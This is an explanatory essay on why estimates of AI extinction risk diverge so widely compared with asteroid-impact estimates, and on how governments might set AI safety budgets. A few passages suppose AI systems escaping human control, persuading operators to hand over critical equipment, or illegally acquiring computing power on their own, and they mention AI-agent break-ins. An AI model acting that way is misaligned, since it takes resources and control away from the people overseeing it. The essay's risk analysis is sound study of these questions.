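In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a tournament lasting several months. AI specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The table gives the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The last column converts them into expected deaths per year, assuming a world population of 8 billion and spreading the risk over 78 years.

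| Group | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 12 million |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 3 million |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 260,000 |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 1 million |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 390,000 |
| Superforecasters, lower quartile | Close to zero | Close to zero |

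The estimate for asteroids in 2017 was about 180 casualties a year, so even the lower-quartile estimate of the danger from AI among AI experts was more than a thousand times higher. But their upper-quartile estimate was 48 times the lower one. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Some participants imagined an AI system persuading the operators of critical equipment to hand over control, while others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. In a follow-up study, the institute found that many disagreements came from broader differences in worldview.

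These figures are four years old and reflect what two groups thought before the systems of the mid-2020s existed. Other surveys have also produced very wide ranges. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes one in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Estimates of AI risk can depend even more on how researchers ask than on whom they ask. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to complete "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The first answer would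 mean about 2 million expected deaths a year, the same as air pollution in the National Research Council's table, and the second about three, the same as shark attacks.

As titotal explains, people who are unsure tend to stay close to the first numbers they see. A question that asks for a percentage leads them toward numbers between 1 and 100, while one that mentions lightning strikes leads them toward very long odds. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by a factor of hundreds. An astronomer's estimate of asteroid risk would be the same under either wording because it is calculated.

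People can also overestimate a rare danger by treating their ignorance about it as a reason to think it fairly likely. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 percent chance of a huge eruption in the next 50 years, because he thinks a lower figure would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

### Whether a good record would help

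Forecasters who have neither data nor a theory might still earn trust through a record of accurate predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such a record is not a good reason to trust forecasts of extinction, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise people who overestimate very small probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, but never goes below 1 percent. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When an event's true probability p is below 1 percent, the second forecaster's expected score is worse by (0.01 − p)². That is never more than 0.0001, and it affects only one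 event in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95 percent chance of scoring better. Under the logarithmic score, another common method, it would take about a hundred million.

Detecting this kind of exaggeration takes so many questions partly because the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore went too far in calling such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

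But such a test would have to use events similar enough to human extinction that skill at predicting them would carry over. Predicting elections well does not show any skill at predicting whether people will lose control of AI. Waiting until 2100 to score the forecasts is not an option either, and if a forecast of extinction were correct, nobody would be alive to score it.

### Why years without a disaster settle so little

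The LessWrong post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) gives a different reason why estimates of AI risk do not converge. It calls a probability canonical if people with different reasonable scientific assumptions would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The post argues that asteroid risk has a canonical probability and AI catastrophe does not.

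The argument starts from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. If two theories compete, then:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that strongly favours one theory eventually outweighs whatever odds a person started with. For example, the estimated number of kilometre-sized asteroids fell from Chapman's 2,000 or more to under a thousand as astronomers kept finding ones that were already in the catalogue.

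A year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a high-risk theory implies a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each of the next ten years, and a low-risk theory implies a 0.01 percent chance. A quiet year then has a probability of 99 percent on the first theory and 99.99 percent on the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.99. After ten quiet years it is about 0.9. Someone who initially gave the theories equal weight would still give the high-risk one about 47.5 percent. If the high-risk theory predicts catastrophe only from much more powerful systems, the quiet years are no evidence against it.

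When the evidence is this weak, the result depends on the starting odds. One method bases these odds on simplicity, halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The length of the description depends on the concepts a person starts with. Someone who thinks mainly about machines pursuing the wrong goals can easily describe a disaster, while someone who thinks mainly about institutions adapting can easily describe a safe outcome. A difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

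Suppose the fearful theory gives a 50 percent chance of eventual catastrophe and the hopeful one 0.1 percent. A person who gives the fearful theory 99 percent of the weight will put the overall chance at about 49.5 percent, while one who gives it 1 percent will put it at about 0.6 percent. According to the author, the difficulty of translating one set of concepts into the other limits how far the two people can differ, so some estimates are still better than others.

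People may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. If an AI model finds many serious software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the warning will make governments act in time. People can interpret the 2026 break-ins by AI agents both ways too, since the companies tightened their controls afterwards.

The mathematics shows that starting assumptions decide the result if the evidence does not distinguish between the theories, but not that the evidence fails to do so. The author's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting assumptions intact is true only for a theory that does not predict a disaster under the conditions of those years. In the example, a thousand years without a disaster would cut the odds of the theory that puts the yearly risk at 1 percent by a factor of about 20,000.

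In the discussion under *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, one reader tested the argument by imagining a planet that no meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon approaching. The reader wrote that it would be absurd for them to call their chance of extinction unknowable. The author agreed, because the inhabitants would understand gravity from watching other objects. The problem with estimating AI risk is therefore that people disagree about the mechanism, and not simply that the catastrophe would be the first of its kind.

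The reader also argued that there is already plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that people who disagree about AI constantly cite it. The author replied that evidence cannot settle the dispute if both theories predict it equally well. That is true, but the reader's point is that the theories differ in some of their predictions. For example, people who expect AI to escape human control usually also expect current training methods to have particular faults, which researchers can look for now. The author's own remedy, to find observations that both sides would interpret the same way, assumes that some evidence can favor one theory over the other.

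The author's second argument is that if an existential catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as some people define it, no one can confirm one by watching for a limited time, because people might still recover later. An estimate of deaths does not have this problem, because people can count deaths.

### Defending forecasts of unique events

Supporters of forecasting reply that people make predictions about AI whether or not they use numbers. The Government Office for Science reported that many experts thought an existential threat "highly unlikely", which one reader could take to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 100,000. The report could have avoided this ambiguity by giving numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that the probabilities of human extinction from AI have too little evidence behind them to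 guide policy.

Forecasts can also be useful when there are few similar cases. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. The figure was 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A changing forecast like this summarises a lot of contradictory news. But the forecasters could watch troops gather, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Forecasts of AI extinction have neither advantage, and are more like a 2021 forecast of whether Russia would invade some country before 2100.

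A firm estimate of a tiny risk may also be less useful for dividing a budget than a rough estimate of a much larger one. The rough estimate of AI risk would matter far more if the AI experts in the lower quartile were right, but asteroids would be the greater danger if the graduates' second answer was right.

Another way to defend a number is to find better reference classes. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several for the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070:

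| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Close to zero | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Known threats of human extinction, including asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI incidents so far | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |

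His overall range was 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that concern about AI does not depend on pure speculation, and that most of the classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

The estimates in the row for inventions vary about tenfold because Freitas-Groff counted inventions both singly and by category. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple average would give a chance of zero. He instead used a standard correction that gives a chance of 0.5 / (n + 1) after n inventions that did not cause extinction. His lowest figure, 0.61 percent, is what the formula gives for 81 inventions, and his highest is close to what it gives for seven.

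Some of the averages in his summary are also impossible. For AI incidents, his second kind of average is 0.139 percent, which is higher than the highest figure in the row. He called the work rough and asked people not to treat it as final. His collection is most useful for showing which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or a low number. People who compare AI with the arrival of humans among other animals will be much more worried than those who compare it with other alleged extinction threats.

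Several researchers have argued that the historical record leads people to underestimate catastrophic risk because an extinction would leave nobody to record it, just as a study of old soldiers would underestimate the dangers of war. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that there is no such bias. The dispute matters for estimates based on history, but much less for asteroids, because astronomers can count the objects that have not hit Earth.

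### The judgement in the asteroid estimate

Asteroid estimates also depend on judgement, above all about how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. When the 2003 team varied this threshold, its highest estimate of deaths from global effects was more than 200 times its lowest. The gap between the quartiles of AI experts' estimates is smaller, at 48-fold. The asteroid estimate also leaves out the chance that people would deflect the asteroid, and titotal thinks there is no reliable empirical method for estimating that chance.

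Specialists therefore accepted the asteroid figure because they agreed on the steps of the calculation and could identify the weak one, not because the figure was precise. They disagreed about the threshold for global catastrophe, but not about the number of kilometre-sized asteroids or how orbits work. Better climate models could narrow the range, and both sides would recognise the improvement. The AI forecasters, by contrast, disagree about which steps the calculation should have.

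The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025) warns that vast numbers of smaller asteroids are still unknown. Astronomers can estimate how many they have missed, so the risk calculation already includes them. Nobody can make a similar allowance for unforeseen ways AI might cause a disaster.

The asteroid calculation multiplies several uncertain numbers, as many models of AI risk do. This method can mislead when the numbers are related. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. According to titotal, Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. In the asteroid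 calculation, each number has its own evidence, from telescopes, orbital mechanics, bomb tests or population maps. A model of AI risk might multiply the chances that people build a powerful AI system, that it has harmful goals and that people fail to stop it. The modeller has to estimate each of these by judgement, and the same underlying mistake could affect all three.

### RAND's comparison of six hazards

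In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, so the same group of researchers had to assess both asteroids and AI. Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered these two hazards and four others:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
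|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 300 m object about every 100,000 years, 3 km object about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear record of past eruptions, with gaps |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term predictions, uncertain later ones |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
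| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The researchers' figures for asteroids are close to those in the 2024 exercise handout. For AI, they gave no probability at all.

The researchers said they did not base the assessment on probabilities because there was too little evidence for several of the hazards, and they would have had low confidence in any estimate for a new or poorly understood risk. They thought even careful surveys of experts would probably fall short. They also said the hazards come from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard, including how it could happen, how it could harm people, societies and ecosystems, and what could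 be done about it.

A government could not use this assessment to rank AI and asteroids by expected deaths. The government had asked RAND to assess the risk, and RAND's choice supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the numbers for AI are unreliable. The researchers still recommended more research and, for risks with uncertainty that research cannot remove, testing plans against many different scenarios.

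The researchers also wrote that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions about safety and use. That makes it hard to decide what a probability for AI should measure. The asteroid estimate is the expected toll if nobody deflects anything, which gives a clear baseline for judging what a deflection would achieve. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. People build the systems, and companies try to make them controllable because customers want products that work. A forecast of 3 percent may include all or only some of the effects of safety institutes, future laws and ordinary engineering. Unless forecasters say which they include, two who agree about the danger could give different numbers.

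### Whether small AI incidents could replace small impacts

Now that AI systems have caused real incidents, someone could try to count them and extend the pattern to larger ones. This would require AI incidents to resemble small asteroid impacts in several ways:

| What the method needs | Asteroid impacts | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large events have the same cause | Objects on similar orbits, obeying the same physics | Varied causes, and the largest events may need systems that do not yet exist |
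| A common measure of size | Energy | Could be deaths, money or the access an AI system gains |
| A steady rate | Roughly steady over thousands of years | May change with each new model |
| A way to correct for missing cases | Astronomers know what their telescopes can detect | Depends on what companies notice and disclose |
| Events do not change later ones | Asteroids do not react | Companies tighten controls and attackers learn |

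Terrorism shows how hard it is to estimate extinction risk even with good data. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of attacks falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. When titotal extended this trend to the whole human population, it gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. He advised against taking the figure seriously. The data covered about three powers of ten in deaths, and he had to extend the trend for another seven. The slope had also changed over the period, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Extending the trend from the edge of the data with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 3 would change the result by a factor of about 30 billion.

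With few incidents, the rate at which they become rarer as cost rises is also a guess. Suppose that in one year 100 AI incidents cost at least $1 million each, and 10 of them cost at least $10 million. If the number keeps falling tenfold for each tenfold rise in cost, the chance of an incident costing at least $1 trillion is 1 in 10,000 per year. If only 5 of the 100 had cost at least $10 million, the same method would give about 1 in 640,000, which is 64 times lower.

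Freitas-Groff tried this approach in 2023, combining the frequency of critical AI incidents with several assumptions about how likely one was to kill everyone. He marked the result "tenuous and poor fit". In titotal's view, AI has caused far too few deaths to draw a useful line, and any line would probably give a very low chance of extinction that applied only to current technology. That low figure would offer little reassurance about future AI, just as the number of road deaths in 1900 was a poor guide to the number in 2000.

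Counting works better for repeated, measurable harms, such as fraud or cyberattacks carried out with AI. Their rate changes, but insurers already deal with risks that change from year to year, and a wrong estimate soon becomes obvious. Such counts could help an AI safety institute estimate expected losses from one kind of misuse, but they would be little help in estimating the chance of losing control of AI.

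*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* has a more promising suggestion for AI risk. People with opposing views could agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on how much it should change their minds. The paper's example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing power on its own.

Suppose the fearful theory gives a 60 percent chance of such an event within three years, and the hopeful theory gives 5 percent. One person starts with 10 percent confidence in the fearful theory, and another starts with 90 percent. If the event happens, the odds of the fearful theory rise twelvefold, and their confidence in it rises to 57 and 99 percent. If it does not, their confidence falls to about 4.5 and 79 percent. They still disagree, but they move in the same direction, and further tests would bring them closer.

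An incident has this effect only if people have committed to a prediction beforehand. The Government Office for Science did not assign a probability to its 2023 scenario about AI agents, so the break-ins of 2026 could not show whether it had overestimated or underestimated the danger. People who fear AI would also have to agree to lower their estimate if the event they named did not happen by the agreed date, even if they believed the real danger was still to come.

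## Deciding on funding without an accepted probability

Governments have to set budgets for AI safety institutes while specialists' estimates of the danger still differ by factors of hundreds or more. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several rules for such spending decisions. Asteroids are a useful check on these rules because a government can compare the spending each rule would justify with the estimate of expected deaths.

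### Break-even analysis

Analysts usually estimate how much a programme reduces a risk and then compare the benefit with the cost. In break-even analysis, they start from the cost and calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify it. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recommended this method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) for federal agencies that cannot quantify a rule's benefits.

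One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It cost at least $200 million more than the benefits the Department of Transportation could count. The department adopted it anyway, partly because some of the drivers who reverse over a child are the child's parents, and the standard value of a life leaves out their anguish. An analyst using the break-even method would ask whether sparing parents that anguish, along with the other uncounted benefits, is worth at least $200 million.

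For a programme meant to prevent a catastrophe, the formula is:

Break-even risk reduction = yearly cost ÷ (value of a life × deaths in the catastrophe)

Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year, a little more than the British AI institute's budget in 2025. At the 2003 NASA team's worldwide value of $1.6 million per life, it has to save an expected 62.5 lives a year to justify its cost. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the programme has to cut the catastrophe's yearly probability by 62.5 in 100 million, or 1 in 1.6 million.

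A higher value of life makes the test easier to pass. US agencies generally value an American life at about $10 million, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026). The 2017 NASA team set its worldwide value at 20 percent of the American one, which comes to about $2.4 million using the Department of Transportation's 2021 figure of $11.8 million.

The table also shows the test for NEO Surveyor, NASA's asteroid telescope, which has an expected lifetime cost of $1.6 billion. The assumptions are the same cautious ones as before, with no benefit for 15 years and full benefits for the next 100.

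| Value of a life | Lives a $100 million programme must save each year | Cut in yearly probability needed (100 million deaths) | Lives NEO Surveyor must save each year, 3% discount rate | The same, 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | 62.5 | 1 in 1.6 million | 49 | 193 |
| $2.4 million | 42 | 1 in 2.4 million | 33 | 129 |
| $10 million | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 8 | 31 |

A government that counted only its own citizens would need a larger reduction in risk to justify the same spending. If 4 percent of the dead were Americans, the United States would need a reduction of about 1 in 400,000, even if it valued each life at $10 million.

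NASA's 2024 planetary defense budget of $296.7 million fails a cost-benefit test if only that year's benefits count. If a life is valued at $1.6 million, the budget would have to save 185 lives a year, more than the 180 yearly casualties that the 2017 team expected from all undiscovered asteroids. But most of the money was for a telescope, and the catalogue it helps to complete will remain useful for about a century. Completing the search would prevent roughly 80 to 100 deaths a year if every deflection succeeded. With these future benefits included, the telescope passes the test at a 3 percent discount rate, but at 7 percent it passes only with the American value of life.

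An AI institute's test results go out of date much sooner, so it has to come closer to repaying its cost every year.

### Imagined disasters and unmeasured reductions

The formula divides by the number of deaths, so a programme passes more easily the larger the imagined disaster. A $100 million programme against an event that would kill all 8 billion people needs to cut the event's yearly probability by only 1 in 128 million. A government could use this to justify spending $100 million on defence against alien invasion, because nobody could show that the programme reduced the probability by less than that.

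With asteroids, the estimate of the hazard prevents this, because no programme can remove more risk than there is. By the 2003 team's figures, an asteroid about 1.6 kilometres across would kill 600 million people and hit about once every 3.3 million years. To pass, a programme costing $100 million a year would have to cut the annual chance of impact by 1 in 9.6 million, or about a third of the risk before any search. Once astronomers have found three-quarters of these asteroids, the remaining chance is about 1 in 13 million a year, so the programme would fail even if it removed all of it.

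For AI, the same calculation shows how much depends on the disputed probability:

| Yearly chance of an AI disaster killing 100 million people | Share of that risk a $100 million programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 62.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | Impossible |

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year. At that level, the institute would have to remove a little over 1 percent of the risk. Many people would find that believable, but nobody has measured it, and the change would be too small to observe directly.

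An institute trying to estimate its effect could count how often its staff found a dangerous fault that a company had missed, and how often the company then fixed it. It would also need to know how often such a fault would otherwise have led to a catastrophe, and specialists have no agreed way to estimate that. The effect could even be negative if the institute's work gave false reassurance.

Sunstein proposed ways to make the method more rigorous. An agency can look for an upper or lower bound on the benefits, or compare them with something that already has an accepted value. If it can do neither, it should say which facts are missing and under what conditions the benefits would exceed the costs, which he calls "conditional justification". A minister defending an AI institute could do this by stating publicly how much the budget assumes the institute will reduce risk. Critics could then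 dispute that figure instead of a general worry.

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubted that officials who cannot estimate a risk can reliably put bounds on it. They may settle on a range too early and ignore less likely but much worse outcomes. He pointed out that agencies had failed to foresee terrorists using airliners as weapons, or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. This objection is fairly serious for AI, where forecasts run from near zero to more than 10 percent. It is weaker for asteroids, since the 2003 team could give a range and explain what produced its high and low ends.

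Farber also warned that break-even analysis encourages officials to treat a decision as yes or no. The Justice Department's proposed rules against prison rape passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stronger ones, but the department refused. An AI institute's budget raises the same problem. To break even, a $1 billion budget would need to cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 160,000, and many people who think $100 million is worthwhile would probably believe the larger budget could do that too. To choose between the two budgets, a government has to know what the extra $900 million would buy.

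U.S. guidance for regulators, issued in 2003, recommends break-even analysis as one of several aids. An order from the White House (2025) reinstated the guidance in place of a 2023 revision. It covers regulations, so it does not require anyone to apply break-even analysis to an institute's budget.

### Paying to find out

Defenders of an AI institute can reply that research is worth paying for before anyone knows how large the risk is, because it helps governments make better decisions later.

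Suppose a government is considering a restriction on a new AI model that would mean losing $50 billion in benefits. The government thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it without the restriction would cause $1 trillion of damage. Without more information, it should allow the release, because the expected damage is $40 billion, less than the cost of the restriction.

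Suppose a test could show for certain whether the model was dangerous. The government would restrict the model only in the 4 percent of cases where the test found a danger, so the expected cost of restriction would be $2 billion. The test would lower the expected loss from $40 billion to $2 billion, so it would be worth up to $38 billion. If it detected only half of the dangerous models, it would still be worth up to $19 billion.

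The exact probability matters less here than in the break-even table. A perfect test costing $100 million would be worth buying if the chance of danger were anywhere between about 1 in 9,500 and 99.8 percent. People whose estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of several hundred could therefore still agree to pay for it.

The argument depends on someone acting on the result. If the government would allow the release whatever the test showed, the test would be worth nothing. Neither AI institute can block a release, so much of the value of their tests depends on companies choosing to respond.

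Information about asteroids is easier to act on because no company has an interest in an asteroid staying on a collision course, but someone still has to pay to deflect it.

### Precaution and the worst case

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle are incoherent because action and inaction both carry risks. For example, a ban on advanced AI would remove one danger but might also delay new medicines, so a government that had to avoid every possible harm could neither ban AI nor allow it.

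Asteroid defense has the same problem on a smaller scale. As a precaution, a government might keep nuclear explosives ready to deflect an asteroid, but somebody could misuse them, as Sagan and Ostro warned. A telescope poses almost no danger, so a precautionary argument for searching for asteroids is much easier to defend.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein accepted that when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, governments may reasonably try to avoid the worst outcome, as long as they consider what they give up by doing so. The strict form of this rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome.

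Taken literally, maximin would reject an AI safety institute. An institute cannot guarantee that no catastrophe will happen, so the worst outcome with one is a catastrophe plus the cost of the institute, which is worse than the same catastrophe without that cost. The rule favours only measures that remove the worst case, such as a worldwide ban that everyone obeyed, and these are usually the most expensive. The same reasoning would reject even a complete asteroid survey, because astronomers might spot a large comet too late to deflect it.

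Farber describes a less extreme rule for people who don't know which of several theories is right. They calculate the expected result of each option under the most optimistic and most pessimistic theories, and take a weighted average. Suppose that a $100 million institute would save 1,000 expected lives a year if the pessimistic theory of AI is correct, and none if the optimistic one is. At $1.6 million per life, the benefit under the pessimistic theory is $1.6 billion. Funding the institute is then worthwhile for anyone who gives that theory a weight of more than 1 in 16.

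That weight expresses how cautious a person wants to be, and no evidence can show that 1 in 20 is wrong and 1 in 10 is right. Nobody has to choose a weight when a programme is worthwhile on every plausible estimate. In the 2003 asteroid study, for example, the search systems repaid their cost within a few years under the low, middle and high estimates.

Worst-case rules also don't help a government divide money between hazards. RAND's 2024 assessment covered six hazards. Among them, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a large asteroid impact could each kill a large part of humanity. A rule that considers only the size of the worst outcome would treat these three almost equally, although by most estimates a large asteroid impact is far less likely this century than a nuclear war.

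In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, proposed what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides what a government spends on preventing a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is the probability at which the spending would be reasonable if it removed the danger completely. For an event that killed a billion people, valued at $1.6 million each, NASA's 2024 planetary defense budget implies a chance of about 1 in 5 million a year. The British institute's £66 million a year implies about 1 in 19 million.

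Anyone who thinks an AI disaster of that size is more likely than 1 in 19 million a year, and that the institute could prevent it, should want a larger budget. But we can't infer from these figures what officials believe about the danger, because NASA's budget grew mostly for other reasons and neither programme could remove its hazard completely.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use probabilities, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, even with rough numbers and without placing any value on future generations. They set aside the popular argument that extinction would prevent vast numbers of future lives, because it would also justify imposing extreme costs on people alive now, which voters would not accept.

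"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent for a decade if the risk is steady. On these figures, an average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

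Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

1. A set of measures against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. The measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the low value of $7 million each.
4. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, which exceeds the cost.

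They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Shulman and Thornley defend with an illustration. They ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, but a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove more than a twentieth of the total risk they start from, and a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter. The estimated cuts are judgements about the effect of vaccines, treaties and research programmes that mostly do not exist yet.

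Part of their case is better supported. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe occur about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. A government could accept this argument without believing any forecast of an unprecedented disaster.

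There is no similar record for AI, which would receive at most $10 billion of the total. On the most cautious assumptions, this spending would repay its cost if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe during the decade. It would need to remove about 0.15 percent of the decade's risk if Ord's estimate for AI is right, or about 3 percent if the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate is right. If the college graduates who answered "1 in 30 million" are right, the spending could not repay its cost even by removing all of the risk.

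Shulman and Thornley write that their conclusion often requires only that the risks "exceed some low value". This is an advantage over arguments that need a precise forecast. But people who dispute the AI probabilities disagree about whether the risk exceeds even that value.

### Jones's model of AI spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) reached much larger sums. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he asked what a similar response would cost.

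His basic formula is:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the chance that AI causes extinction. The effectiveness η is the percentage by which that chance falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. With a 1 percent risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so the country should spend nearly 2 percent of GDP.

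Jones then built a fuller model. Its main case assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

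In Gilson's article, Jones said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." He suggested at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, about a thousand times NASA's planetary defense budget.

These recommendations may be too large. In the main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, which is worth $50,000 to each American at $10 million per life. But spending 15.8 percent of annual GDP per person (about $85,000) comes to more than $130,000 over ten years, which seems to be more than twice what the benefit is worth. The likely reason is that the model measures spending over a ten-year period but values a life in single years of consumption. Correcting this mismatch would make the best amount zero in the main case, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeded about 2.4 percent.

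Even so, large spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile, because the corrected result assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk. The first few billion dollars might do far more good than that assumption implies if they paid for neglected research. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so Jones used wide ranges in his simulations. The best amount to spend is zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, but that figure results from those ranges and is not an estimate of the chance that AI safety spending is useless.

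Jones notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid a kilometre or more across will hit in the next decade is roughly 1 in 1.4 million, thousands of times lower than his figure for AI. If asteroid surveys were only as effective as he assumes AI safety spending is, the optimal spending on them under his model would be zero. The surveys are worth funding because a few billion dollars can remove most of the remaining risk.

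### GiveWell's review of asteroid detection

GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the most effective uses of charitable money, had an accepted estimate of asteroid risk and still did not find the funding decision easy. In a short review of asteroid detection published a month after the Chelyabinsk airburst, GiveWell (2013) called the risk "extremely quantifiable" compared with other global catastrophes and cited the National Research Council's estimate of 91 deaths a year.

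GiveWell considered two options for donors: helping pay for Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope that the B612 Foundation wanted to build, or lobbying governments to build one. It also looked at who else was working on the problem. NASA was spending about $20 million a year, and the National Research Council had estimated that $50 million a year would complete the 140-metre search by 2030. Congress also seemed interested. GiveWell recommended neither option and described its review as too brief to settle the question.

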